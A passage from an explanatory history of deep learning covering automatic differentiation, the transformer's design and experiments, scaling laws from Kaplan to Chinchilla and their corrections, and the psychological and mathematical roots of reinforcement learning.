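In *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) consider a stronger objection, that deep learning may have won fairly because it kept improving with more data and computing power, and shared hardware lets ideas compete on equal terms. They reply that the terms are equal only for ideas that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, as the transformer does. Nobody uses other hardware because the software doesn't support it, and the software doesn't support it because nobody uses it. They want chip designers to make today's specialised chips more programmable, as Nvidia once did with graphics cards. This seems a sensible precaution even if no better idea is currently losing, since nobody can tell in advance which operations one would need.

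### Old mathematics, missing software

Reverse mode is the most science-led invention so far. Linnainmaa derived it from calculus, and the explanation was complete from the start. One can prove that the method gives the correct slopes and that computing them takes a small multiple of the work of the original calculation. The theory also predicted specifically how much computation was needed, and Baydin's timings confirmed this. But it did not predict that following these slopes would lead a large network to good weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams found this by experiment, and the reasons are still only partly understood.

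The frameworks are harder to classify. Their developers adapted earlier software, as engineering-led innovators do, but they already understood why it worked, so the question of when an explanation arrived hardly applies. Automatic differentiation as a whole was limited by a shortage of software that connected the known mathematics to fast hardware in a language researchers already used. Speelpenning's program shows that some of this software existed by 1980, in a field that machine learning researchers did not follow.

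Missing software does not explain why deep learning took until 2012 to succeed. LeCun had the neural network simulator SN from 1987, and Krizhevsky's network and Schmidhuber's group both won their contests without the later frameworks. Those frameworks mattered most after 2012, because they made it easy to try new networks. Much of the trial and error in deep learning since then has depended on automatic differentiation, a mathematical method that did not itself come from trial and error.

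## The transformer

In 2017, a team of eight at Google published the transformer, a network for translating text. It was the most important result of easy trial and error with network designs, and almost every large language model since has used it or a close variant.

### Reading one word at a time

Before 2017 the usual network for text was recurrent. It reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word:

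new state = f(current word, old state)

Translation systems used two recurrent networks. The encoder read the original sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation from the encoder's final state. Most systems used long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, with extra controls on what the state keeps.

A recurrent network updates its state one word at a time, and the update for word 50 requires the state after word 49. A graphics card therefore cannot spread the words of a sentence across its many processors. It can process many sentences at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits how many when the sentences are long.

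Long sentences also make learning harder. In the backward pass, each step through the sentence multiplies the slope by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only half a percent of the slope is left after 50 steps, so the network learns little from distant words. LSTMs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Attention before 2017

Attention began as a fix for recurrent translation models. The encoder's final state has the same length whether a sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck, since translations got rapidly worse as sentences grew longer. So they kept the encoder's state at every word. Before the decoder wrote each new word, a small network scored how well each stored state matched the decoder's current state. The scores became weights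 that add up to 1, and the decoder received the weighted average of the stored states.

They tested this on English-to-French translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. After about five days of training on sentences of up to 50 words, the network without attention scored 17.82 and the network with attention scored 26.75. The gap widened with sentence length, as the bottleneck idea implied, and the attention network did not get worse on sentences of 50 words or more. An older system that translated phrase by phrase scored higher on the full test, at 33.30. After longer training, the attention network narrowly beat it on sentences without rare words.

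Bahdanau and colleagues had identified a fault and correctly predicted the effect of fixing it. But their encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training remained sequential.

### How a transformer works

The Google team removed recurrence and kept attention. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base version). In self-attention, it updates every token's list at the same time, using the lists of the other tokens.

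The network first multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights to get three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. The names suggest a database, where a query matches certain keys and returns the values stored under them. To update one token, the network does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score.
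2. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key.
3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total, a step called softmax. This gives positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

For a whole text, with one row per token in the tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

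In the phrase "steep river bank", the query for "bank" might be (2, 0, 1, 1). Each word's value has two numbers, one for its connection with water and one for its connection with money. In a real network, training sets these numbers, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
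| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The value for "bank" was evenly split between water and money, but the weighted sum, about (7.9, 1.2), leans heavily towards water. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, uses the same word in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to carry information about "bank" through every word up to "river", while a transformer can connect the two in one step.

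The division by √d comes from a short probability argument. If the numbers in queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores would have variance d. With keys of 64 numbers, a typical score would be about 8 in size. Since e⁸ is almost 3,000, one token would often get nearly all the weight, and the slopes would be close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why scores had worked badly with long keys without the division.

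The full design has several more parts:

- **Multiple heads.** A single average blends everything together, so the base version runs eight smaller attention calculations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. One head can connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its object.
- **Position encodings.** Self-attention ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. The network therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's list, which differs for every position. The team expected this pattern to make relative distances easy to learn.
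- **Feed-forward networks.** After attention, a small network with ReLUs processes each token separately.
- **Residual connections.** The network adds each part's input to its output. Addition passes slopes back unchanged, as in the postage table, so even the first layer gets a usable signal. The idea came from the image network that won the ImageNet contest in 2015.
- **Masking.** While the decoder learns to predict the next token, the network gives all later tokens a weight of zero so that it cannot copy the answer.

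### The cost of a layer

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer for a text of n tokens with d numbers each.

| Type of layer | Arithmetic, roughly | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |

For 50 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers, self-attention takes about 1.3 million multiplications and a recurrent layer about 13 million. They take the same number at 512 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens self-attention takes about 20 times as many as the recurrent layer.

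The comparison overstates the transformer's savings because it leaves out the feed-forward networks. With the 2017 settings, these take about 8 × n × d² multiplications, or 105 million for the same 50 tokens. A complete transformer layer therefore saves little or no arithmetic. Its advantage is that a chip can do most of the arithmetic in parallel.

### The 2017 experiments

The team trained every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The English-to-German training data contained about 4.5 million sentence pairs.

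| System | BLEU, English to German | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier single network | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier group of networks | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Base transformer, trained for 12 hours | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Big transformer, trained for 3.5 days | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-to-German translation, the base transformer beat every earlier system with about a sixth of the training compute of the best single model. On English to French, it scored only 38.1 BLEU, below several older networks. The paper gives the big version's English-to-French score as 41.8 in its abstract and 41.0 in its discussion of results, while the best earlier ensemble scored 41.29.

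Vaswani and colleagues also varied the base model, which scored 25.8 on a separate set of German test sentences.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of eight | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Position encodings learned in training instead of sines | 25.7 |
| 1,024 numbers per token instead of 512 | 26.0 |

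The sinusoidal position encoding had the most mathematical justification, but replacing it with learned embeddings made almost no difference. Depth and dropout mattered much more. "Attention Is All You Need" reports no test without residual connections or feed-forward networks, so its ablations do not show that attention alone is enough for translation.

### Why the team wanted to replace recurrence

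The main motive for the transformer was speed. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, told the investment firm a16z in an interview that his group had been working on problems from Google's search engine, with trillions of words of training data. Very simple networks that ignored word order beat recurrent ones on these problems, because they trained 10 to 20 times faster and could learn from more data. But they could not distinguish a request for nearby restaurants except Italian ones from a request for Italian restaurants except nearby ones. He wanted a network that could use the relations between words and still suit "modern accelerator hardware".

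Uszkoreit told Ars Technica (2024) that self-attention could be "more efficient and, as a result, also more effective". Noam Shazeer, who proposed the scaled scores and the multiple heads, favored attention for similar reasons. He said "Heck yeah!" when he overheard colleagues talking about replacing LSTMs with attention. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he complains that a chip spends 99 percent of its time fetching weights from memory unless it processes many examples together, and that when it does, LSTMs fill the memory.

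Ideas about language had less influence. The team knew that distant words can change a word's meaning, but this only gave them a requirement for the network. Years later, Uszkoreit suggested to a16z that human understanding may not be sequential, because people sometimes understand a shouted sentence all at once, after a half-second delay. He called such arguments "subtle and tricky". He also said that nobody had ever understood language well enough to turn a theory of it into a working program, and that methods that do not need such a theory were more practical.

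Theory did contribute one reason. The longest-path column in the table comes from a 2001 analysis by Hochreiter, Bengio and others of why recurrent networks learn poorly over long distances.

### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

The team settled most details by experiment. Uszkoreit's announcement says they chose the number of steps "empirically", and the paper credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants". Aidan Gomez, an intern on the project, has described weeks of removing parts and adding others to see what helped.

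Later changes came about in the same way. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried new versions of the feed-forward network. The original multiplies a token's list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a ReLU, and multiplies by a second table. A gated version multiplies the list by two different tables, usually passes one result through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two results number by number. Shazeer shrank the gated layers by a third so that all versions had the same number of weights and amount of computation.

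After 524,288 training steps, the loss was 1.677 for the original and 1.636 for SwiGLU, a gated version with a smooth function in place of the ReLU. Shazeer ran each full experiment only once, but he repeated shorter runs four times, and there the gap was at least five times the variation between runs. Even a gated version with no nonlinear function beat the original, which suggests that the multiplication matters more than the function. He offered no explanation for the improvements and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

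*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) supported this result by comparing many proposed changes under the same conditions. A close relative of SwiGLU lowered the loss from the original's 1.865 to 1.807. Several other changes made the loss worse, including the Evolved Transformer, which Google had found by automated search. According to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), SwiGLU had become the most widely used version in recent language models.

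### What theory has explained since

Several later results explain choices that engineers had already made. In 2021 Yihe Dong and colleagues proved that in a deep stack of only attention layers, the tokens' lists of numbers rapidly become the same, because each layer averages them. Residual connections and feed-forward networks counteract this, so the 2017 transformer needed parts that its ablations never tested.

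The 2017 team had to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps. In 2020 Ruibin Xiong and colleagues traced this need to the position of the normalization step, which rescales each token's numbers. They showed that training is more stable if normalization comes before attention instead of after the addition. OpenAI had already made this change in GPT-2 in 2019.

Theorists have also proved limits on what a transformer can compute if it answers immediately, and shown that it can compute more if it writes out intermediate steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published such a proof in 2023, after engineers had found that models solve more problems this way.

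Rotary position encoding comes closest to a design change that began with theory. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues started from the requirement that attention scores should depend on how far apart two tokens are, and found a way to rotate queries and keys that meets it. The method guarantees this property, but only experiments could show that the property improves a language model. Most open language models now use the method.

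### State-space and hybrid models

The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so designers have kept looking for more efficient kinds. By mid-2023 they had proposed dozens, but none had replaced standard attention outside a few niches.

State-space models have more theory behind them. Like recurrent networks, they carry a state of fixed size, but their basic update has no nonlinear step:

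new state = A × old state + B × current token

If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is A²B × the first token + AB × the second + B × the third. A chip can calculate these terms in parallel. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues derived a table A that makes the state a compressed record of the input so far, in the form of the polynomial that best fits it. Models built on this table did very well on tests with long inputs, so the original idea was science-led.

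The later steps relied more on experiment. In 2022 researchers found that a simplified version of the table worked about as well. The models were still weak at language, and Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small artificial tasks to find out why. One task came from interpretability research at Anthropic, which had found attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. State-space models did this badly, so Fu and Dao's team designed a layer that could do it. In this case an explanation of how transformers work did change the design of a competing architecture. Gu and Dao's Mamba (2023) made the update depend on the current token, so that the model can keep some tokens and ignore others. In 2024 they proved that certain state-space models are equivalent to a form of attention, and used the proof to write a faster version of Mamba.

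A fixed-size state has the same bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues set out to remove, so many designers build hybrids that add a few attention layers. AI21's Jamba (2024) has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) has one for every nine. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has one for every three layers of a related recurrent type, and Alibaba kept a hybrid design for Qwen3.5 in 2026. No theory gives the right proportion, so designers choose it by testing.

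The Chinese company MiniMax used a method that needs less computation than full attention in a June 2025 model, but returned to full attention in October after finding that the method was less accurate on problems with several steps of reasoning. Nobody outside the companies that build the largest closed models knows how many of those models are hybrids.

### What the team knew in advance

The transformer's central idea came from Bahdanau's earlier attention mechanism and from the wish to make better use of graphics cards. Compute does not seem to have been scarce. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs reported in the 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly half of what the best earlier group of networks needed for English-to-German translation, although the estimate leaves out failed experiments.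 Data was not the obstacle either, since the team used standard public datasets. Uszkoreit stresses the range of skills involved, from fast code to optimizers, and says that no single person would have had them all.

Before building anything, the team could correctly explain why a transformer would be fast, because counting the sequential steps is enough to show that it suits parallel chips. They could not explain why it would translate better than recurrent networks given the same compute, and there is still no complete explanation. Their theory predicted faster training and easier learning over long distances, but it did not predict a BLEU score. They could also infer little from it about what the design would later do. Shazeer told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how few resources people needed to adapt one trained transformer to many tasks, and Uszkoreit told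 Ars Technica that the team had high hopes but had not quite foreseen products like ChatGPT.

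## Scaling laws

The transformer's designers could not tell in advance how much better a larger model would be. Other researchers began measuring this in the same year. They found that a network's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute increase. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. Developers can use it to estimate a much larger model's loss from the results of small ones before they pay to train it.

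### Measuring the curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran the first broad survey at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data, which took about 50 years of graphics card time. Once a network had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law:

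error = a × (amount of data)^−b

On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and b is its steepness.

Existing theory mostly implied that the exponent b would be 0.5, as in the VC bound, or 1. Hestness's team usually measured values between 0.07 and 0.35, and for networks that predict the next word, b was 0.0656. Halving the error takes four times as much data when b is 0.5, and about 39,000 times as much when b is 0.0656. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same b, and better designs moved the line down without making it steeper.

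*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) did the same for transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights. A language model's loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.69. Kaplan's team found that loss fell as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, in each case when the other two were not limiting performance.

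| Quantity | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 5 percent lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 6 percent lower |
| Compute, C | proportional to C^−0.050 | 3 percent lower |

The first formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion weights and 1.99 for ten billion. The numbers of layers and attention heads mattered very little if the total number of weights stayed the same.

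These formulas cannot hold at every scale, because they would eventually bring the loss to zero, and text is partly unpredictable. If "She ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, no model can have an average loss below 0.69 on that word. Kaplan's team knew that the curves had to level off. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at very large scales, and from the point where they crossed, the team guessed that the lowest possible loss might be about 1.7 per token.

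### Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team concluded that most extra compute should go into size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion weights on 270 billion tokens.

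Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind after training more than 400 models. They used three methods of estimation, one of which fitted this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. The next term is the loss from having too few weights, and the last is the loss from having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.693, A = 406.4, α = 0.339, B = 410.7 and β = 0.285. All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times larger.

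Hoffmann's team tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. The three loss rows below come from putting each model's size and amount of training data into the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.22 | 0.14 |
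| Total, including E | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The gain cannot all be credited to the new balance, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam. Hoffmann's team had only these two large-scale runs. Still, they predicted before the run that a model about a quarter of the size would perform better, and it did.

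### Finding the mistake

Hoffmann's team suspected that the learning rate schedule had affected Kaplan's results. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's method, then corrected it one step at a time while tracking the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Hoffmann's exponent is about 0.5. Kaplan's was 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size.

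| Version of the method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup, when the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each budget | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference. The last layer mattered because it turns a token's list of numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and Kaplan's vocabulary had 50,257 entries. One of his small models had 2 layers and 128 numbers per token. He counted about 390,000 weights in it, which left out the 6.4 million in its vocabulary table. In a model with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token, the table holds only about 5 percent of the weights. His count therefore greatly understated the size of small models and the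 computation they needed, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with computation than it did.

The warmup distorted the results in the same direction. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train on more text than they needed.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the same counting error by another method. They generated artificial training results from Hoffmann's formula, counted weights as Kaplan had, kept to his small model sizes, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Because these results came from Hoffmann's formula, Kaplan's exponent was a fair description of small models but a bad guide to large ones. Developers had no theory of the exponent, which might have revealed this, and found out only after spending large sums on oversized models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,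 still attributes the mistake to runs that Kaplan's team stopped too early.

Hoffmann's paper had errors too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by the research group Epoch AI, argued that the uncertainty Hoffmann reported was far too small for the number of models trained. Refitting changed E to 1.817 and the size exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, which agrees better with Hoffmann's other two methods. The remaining errors are much smaller than Kaplan's. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the most popular of the three methods assumes a symmetrical curve, although the real one is lopsided. They estimate that this error wasted about $1.4 million of compute for Meta's Llama 3.

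### Dividing a budget

Two approximations are enough to plan a training run. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much, so

C = 6 × N × D

Hoffmann's results also imply about 20 training tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Substituting this gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C ÷ 120. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP:

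- N = √(10²³ ÷ 120), or about 29 billion weights
- D = 20 × 29 billion, or about 580 billion tokens

Kaplan's rule would have put the same budget into about 220 billion weights, leaving enough compute for only about 75 billion tokens.

The factor of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Many developers therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The rule also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. Developers who have to reuse text face a different trade-off, and researchers disagree about it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends larger models that see the text fewer times. It argues that a 2023 study gave the opposite advice because it applied Hoffmann's constants to a different dataset, which they did not fit.

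### Why a power law?

Kaplan's team compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. They hoped somebody would find a theory that explains their formulas, as statistical mechanics explains the gas law by deriving it from the motion of molecules. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still considered predicting scaling laws an open problem. Researchers have proposed several partial explanations, which make different predictions.

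**Language itself.** Words follow Zipf's law, under which a few are very common and most are rare. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives power laws for the loss from this kind of regularity, step by step, but leaves open why language has it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict a number. Their argument has three steps:

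1. The statistical link between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β. A dataset of D tokens has random noise of about 1 ÷ √D, so a model can only detect links up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).
2. Seeing n earlier tokens leaves an avoidable uncertainty about the next one that shrinks as n^−γ.
3. The loss above the floor therefore falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta's team measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories. If β were 1, four times as much text would double the usable distance and cut the loss above the floor by about 20 percent. The team reports that the predicted and measured exponents match closely on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

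This is the most science-like result so far, but it covers only the effect of data, and only on small datasets. The prediction is also not fully independent of training, because long sequences can't be counted directly and the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained transformers.

A network stores more features than its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, so the features overlap and interfere. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows in a toy model that this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to width, almost regardless of how common each feature is. If a transformer keeps its shape as it grows, its number of weights, N, grows with the cube of its width, so the loss should fall as N^−⅓. Hoffmann's fitted exponent for size was 0.339. The agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence for this explanation,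 since other mechanisms could also produce an exponent near one third.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The data contained no power laws, but the loss still followed them. This is strong evidence that scaling laws don't require power laws in language, though language may still set the exponents. When the team trained on progressively simpler imitations of English, the size exponent changed steadily while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. This seems to conflict with Cagnetta's theory, because in the simplest imitation each word depends only on the previous one, so there are no long-range links to learn. The two teams trained under different conditions, so the conflict may be less direct than it looks.

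### Predicting abilities

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. But it could not predict the result of a reasoning test, where GPT-4 reversed a trend of larger models doing worse. In 2021 a group of 73 human forecasters predicted that the best score on the MMLU benchmark would be 63.4 percent in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early.

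In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that large models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3 models with up to several billion weights scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but the model with 13 billion did much better.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps result from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. As the chance that each token is right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict scoring rule.

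This explains many of the jumps, but it does not make abilities much easier to forecast. People usually need the whole answer to be right, and a smooth score chosen after the fact does not predict when a model will become useful. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even when researchers used smooth scores. In a paper the same year on why abilities have been so hard to predict, Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how a model spreads probability over the specific wrong answers, which the loss does not measure. Developers can now extrapolate many benchmark scores from smaller models, but they still have no general way to foresee an ability nobody is testing for.

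### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use more computation work best in the long run. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, which helped at first but later held the programs back. Search and learning kept improving because computing got cheaper.

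Scaling laws seem to support Sutton, since Hestness and Kaplan both found that design details matter much less than scale. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days of Sutton's essay that people still supplied knowledge, only in different places, by designing convolutional networks to tolerate shifts in position and by labelling ImageNet. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, so how developers use compute matters as well as how much they have. A good idea can also help more at larger scale, as Epoch AI argues the change from LSTMs to transformers did. Sutton's lesson is hard to test, because he does not say when "in the end" is.

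Richard Sutton disputes the popular view that large language models are the best proof of his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models learn to imitate what people write, not to predict what will happen in the world, and that they have no real goal. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of what the essay warned about.

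### Scaling in 2026

Part of what Sutton wanted is already common. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have added a large amount of reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics card time to measure how this scales. Their scores followed S-shaped curves, which rise and then flatten, and fits to the early part of a run predicted the rest fairly well. The level where a curve flattens depends on the method and the problems, so there is no simple rule like 20 tokens per weight. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to the harm done by training too hard against an imperfect reward.

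Scaling up text training is no longer the only obvious route to better models. According to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, models' abilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely reason. Scaling laws normally hold the kind of data fixed, so they cannot predict such progress.

### How the laws fit the four questions

The idea of scaling laws came from measurement, before the deep learning boom. In 1993 a Bell Labs group that included Vapnik and Jackel, who later made the bets about neural networks, fitted power laws to small classifiers so that researchers could abandon poor ones early. Theory had suggested the shape of the curve, but with the wrong steepness.

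Developers began to rely on the scaling laws without a complete explanation of them. There still isn't one, although Cagnetta's and Liu's teams can each explain part of them. Compute was scarce, because a reliable curve takes hundreds of training runs. Care was also lacking, since Kaplan's main errors were in counting weights and choosing settings.

Scaling laws have predicted results better than anything else in deep learning so far. Hoffmann's team worked out a better model size before training a model of that size, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. Both extrapolated from measured curves, so scaling laws fall between science-led and engineering-led innovation.

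## Reinforcement learning from animal psychology to language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models further after they have been trained on text, but the method is much older than language models. A program tries actions, receives a number that rates the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rated highly. The method grew out of experiments on animals and the mathematics of planning.

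### Learning from surprise

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open from inside, for example by pulling a loop, and timed their escapes. From this work he drew the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In Russia, Ivan Pavlov studied signals instead of actions, and found that dogs start to salivate at a sound if they regularly hear it before they are fed.

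In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that once rats had learned that one cue predicted an outcome, they learned almost nothing about a second cue added to the first. This effect, called blocking, contradicted psychologists' early assumption that animals link a cue to whatever closely follows it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit blocking with establishing that animals learn mainly from errors in their predictions.

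In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into a formula, where V is the strength of a cue's prediction:

change in V = learning rate × (outcome − total V of all the cues present)

Suppose a dog repeatedly hears a bell before food, with the food counted as 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The bell's V rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1. If the experimenter adds a light once V is close to 1, the error is about 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains almost nothing, which is Kamin's result.

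The formula also predicted an effect that nobody had yet seen. If the experimenter trains the bell and the light separately until each has a V of 1, then presents them together with the usual food, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, so both cues should weaken even though the food still comes. Later experiments confirmed this.

Rescorla and Wagner's model treats each trial as one event, with no order in time, so it can't explain why a dog also starts to respond to a light that only ever comes before the bell.

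### Bellman's equation

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman was working on a different problem, how to choose a series of decisions when the reward may come only at the end. His equation defines the value of a state, meaning a situation that a decision-maker can be in:

value of a state = the highest available (reward + γ × value of the next state)

The decision-maker picks the action that makes the bracket largest. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a light leads to a bell, the bell leads to food worth 1, and γ is 0.9, then the bell is worth 1 and the light 0.9.

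Bellman called the method of calculating such values dynamic programming. It usually works backward from the end and requires complete knowledge of where each action leads, which an animal does not have.

### Temporal-difference learning

In the late 1970s the US Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts to assess a hypothesis by the physiologist Harry Klopf. He thought that single neurons seek a local equivalent of pleasure and avoid a local equivalent of pain. Andrew Barto joined the project after his doctorate, and Richard Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, became his student.

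Barto (2019) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* first being surprised by how few computer scientists had studied trial and error. Many who thought they were studying it were studying error correction instead. The postage neuron learned from the true price of a parcel, whereas one of Thorndike's cats found out only whether its last attempt had worked.

Sutton's temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates a prediction at every moment, using the next prediction as a guide:

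TD error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

new V(current state) = old V(current state) + learning rate × TD error

Suppose the bell already has a V of 1 and the light has a V of 0. When the bell follows the light, no food has come yet, so the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's V rises to 0.45. The next time, the error is 0.45 and V rises to 0.675. V approaches 0.9, the value Bellman's equation gives, although the learner needs no model of what leads to what. The rule also explains why the dog responds to the light.

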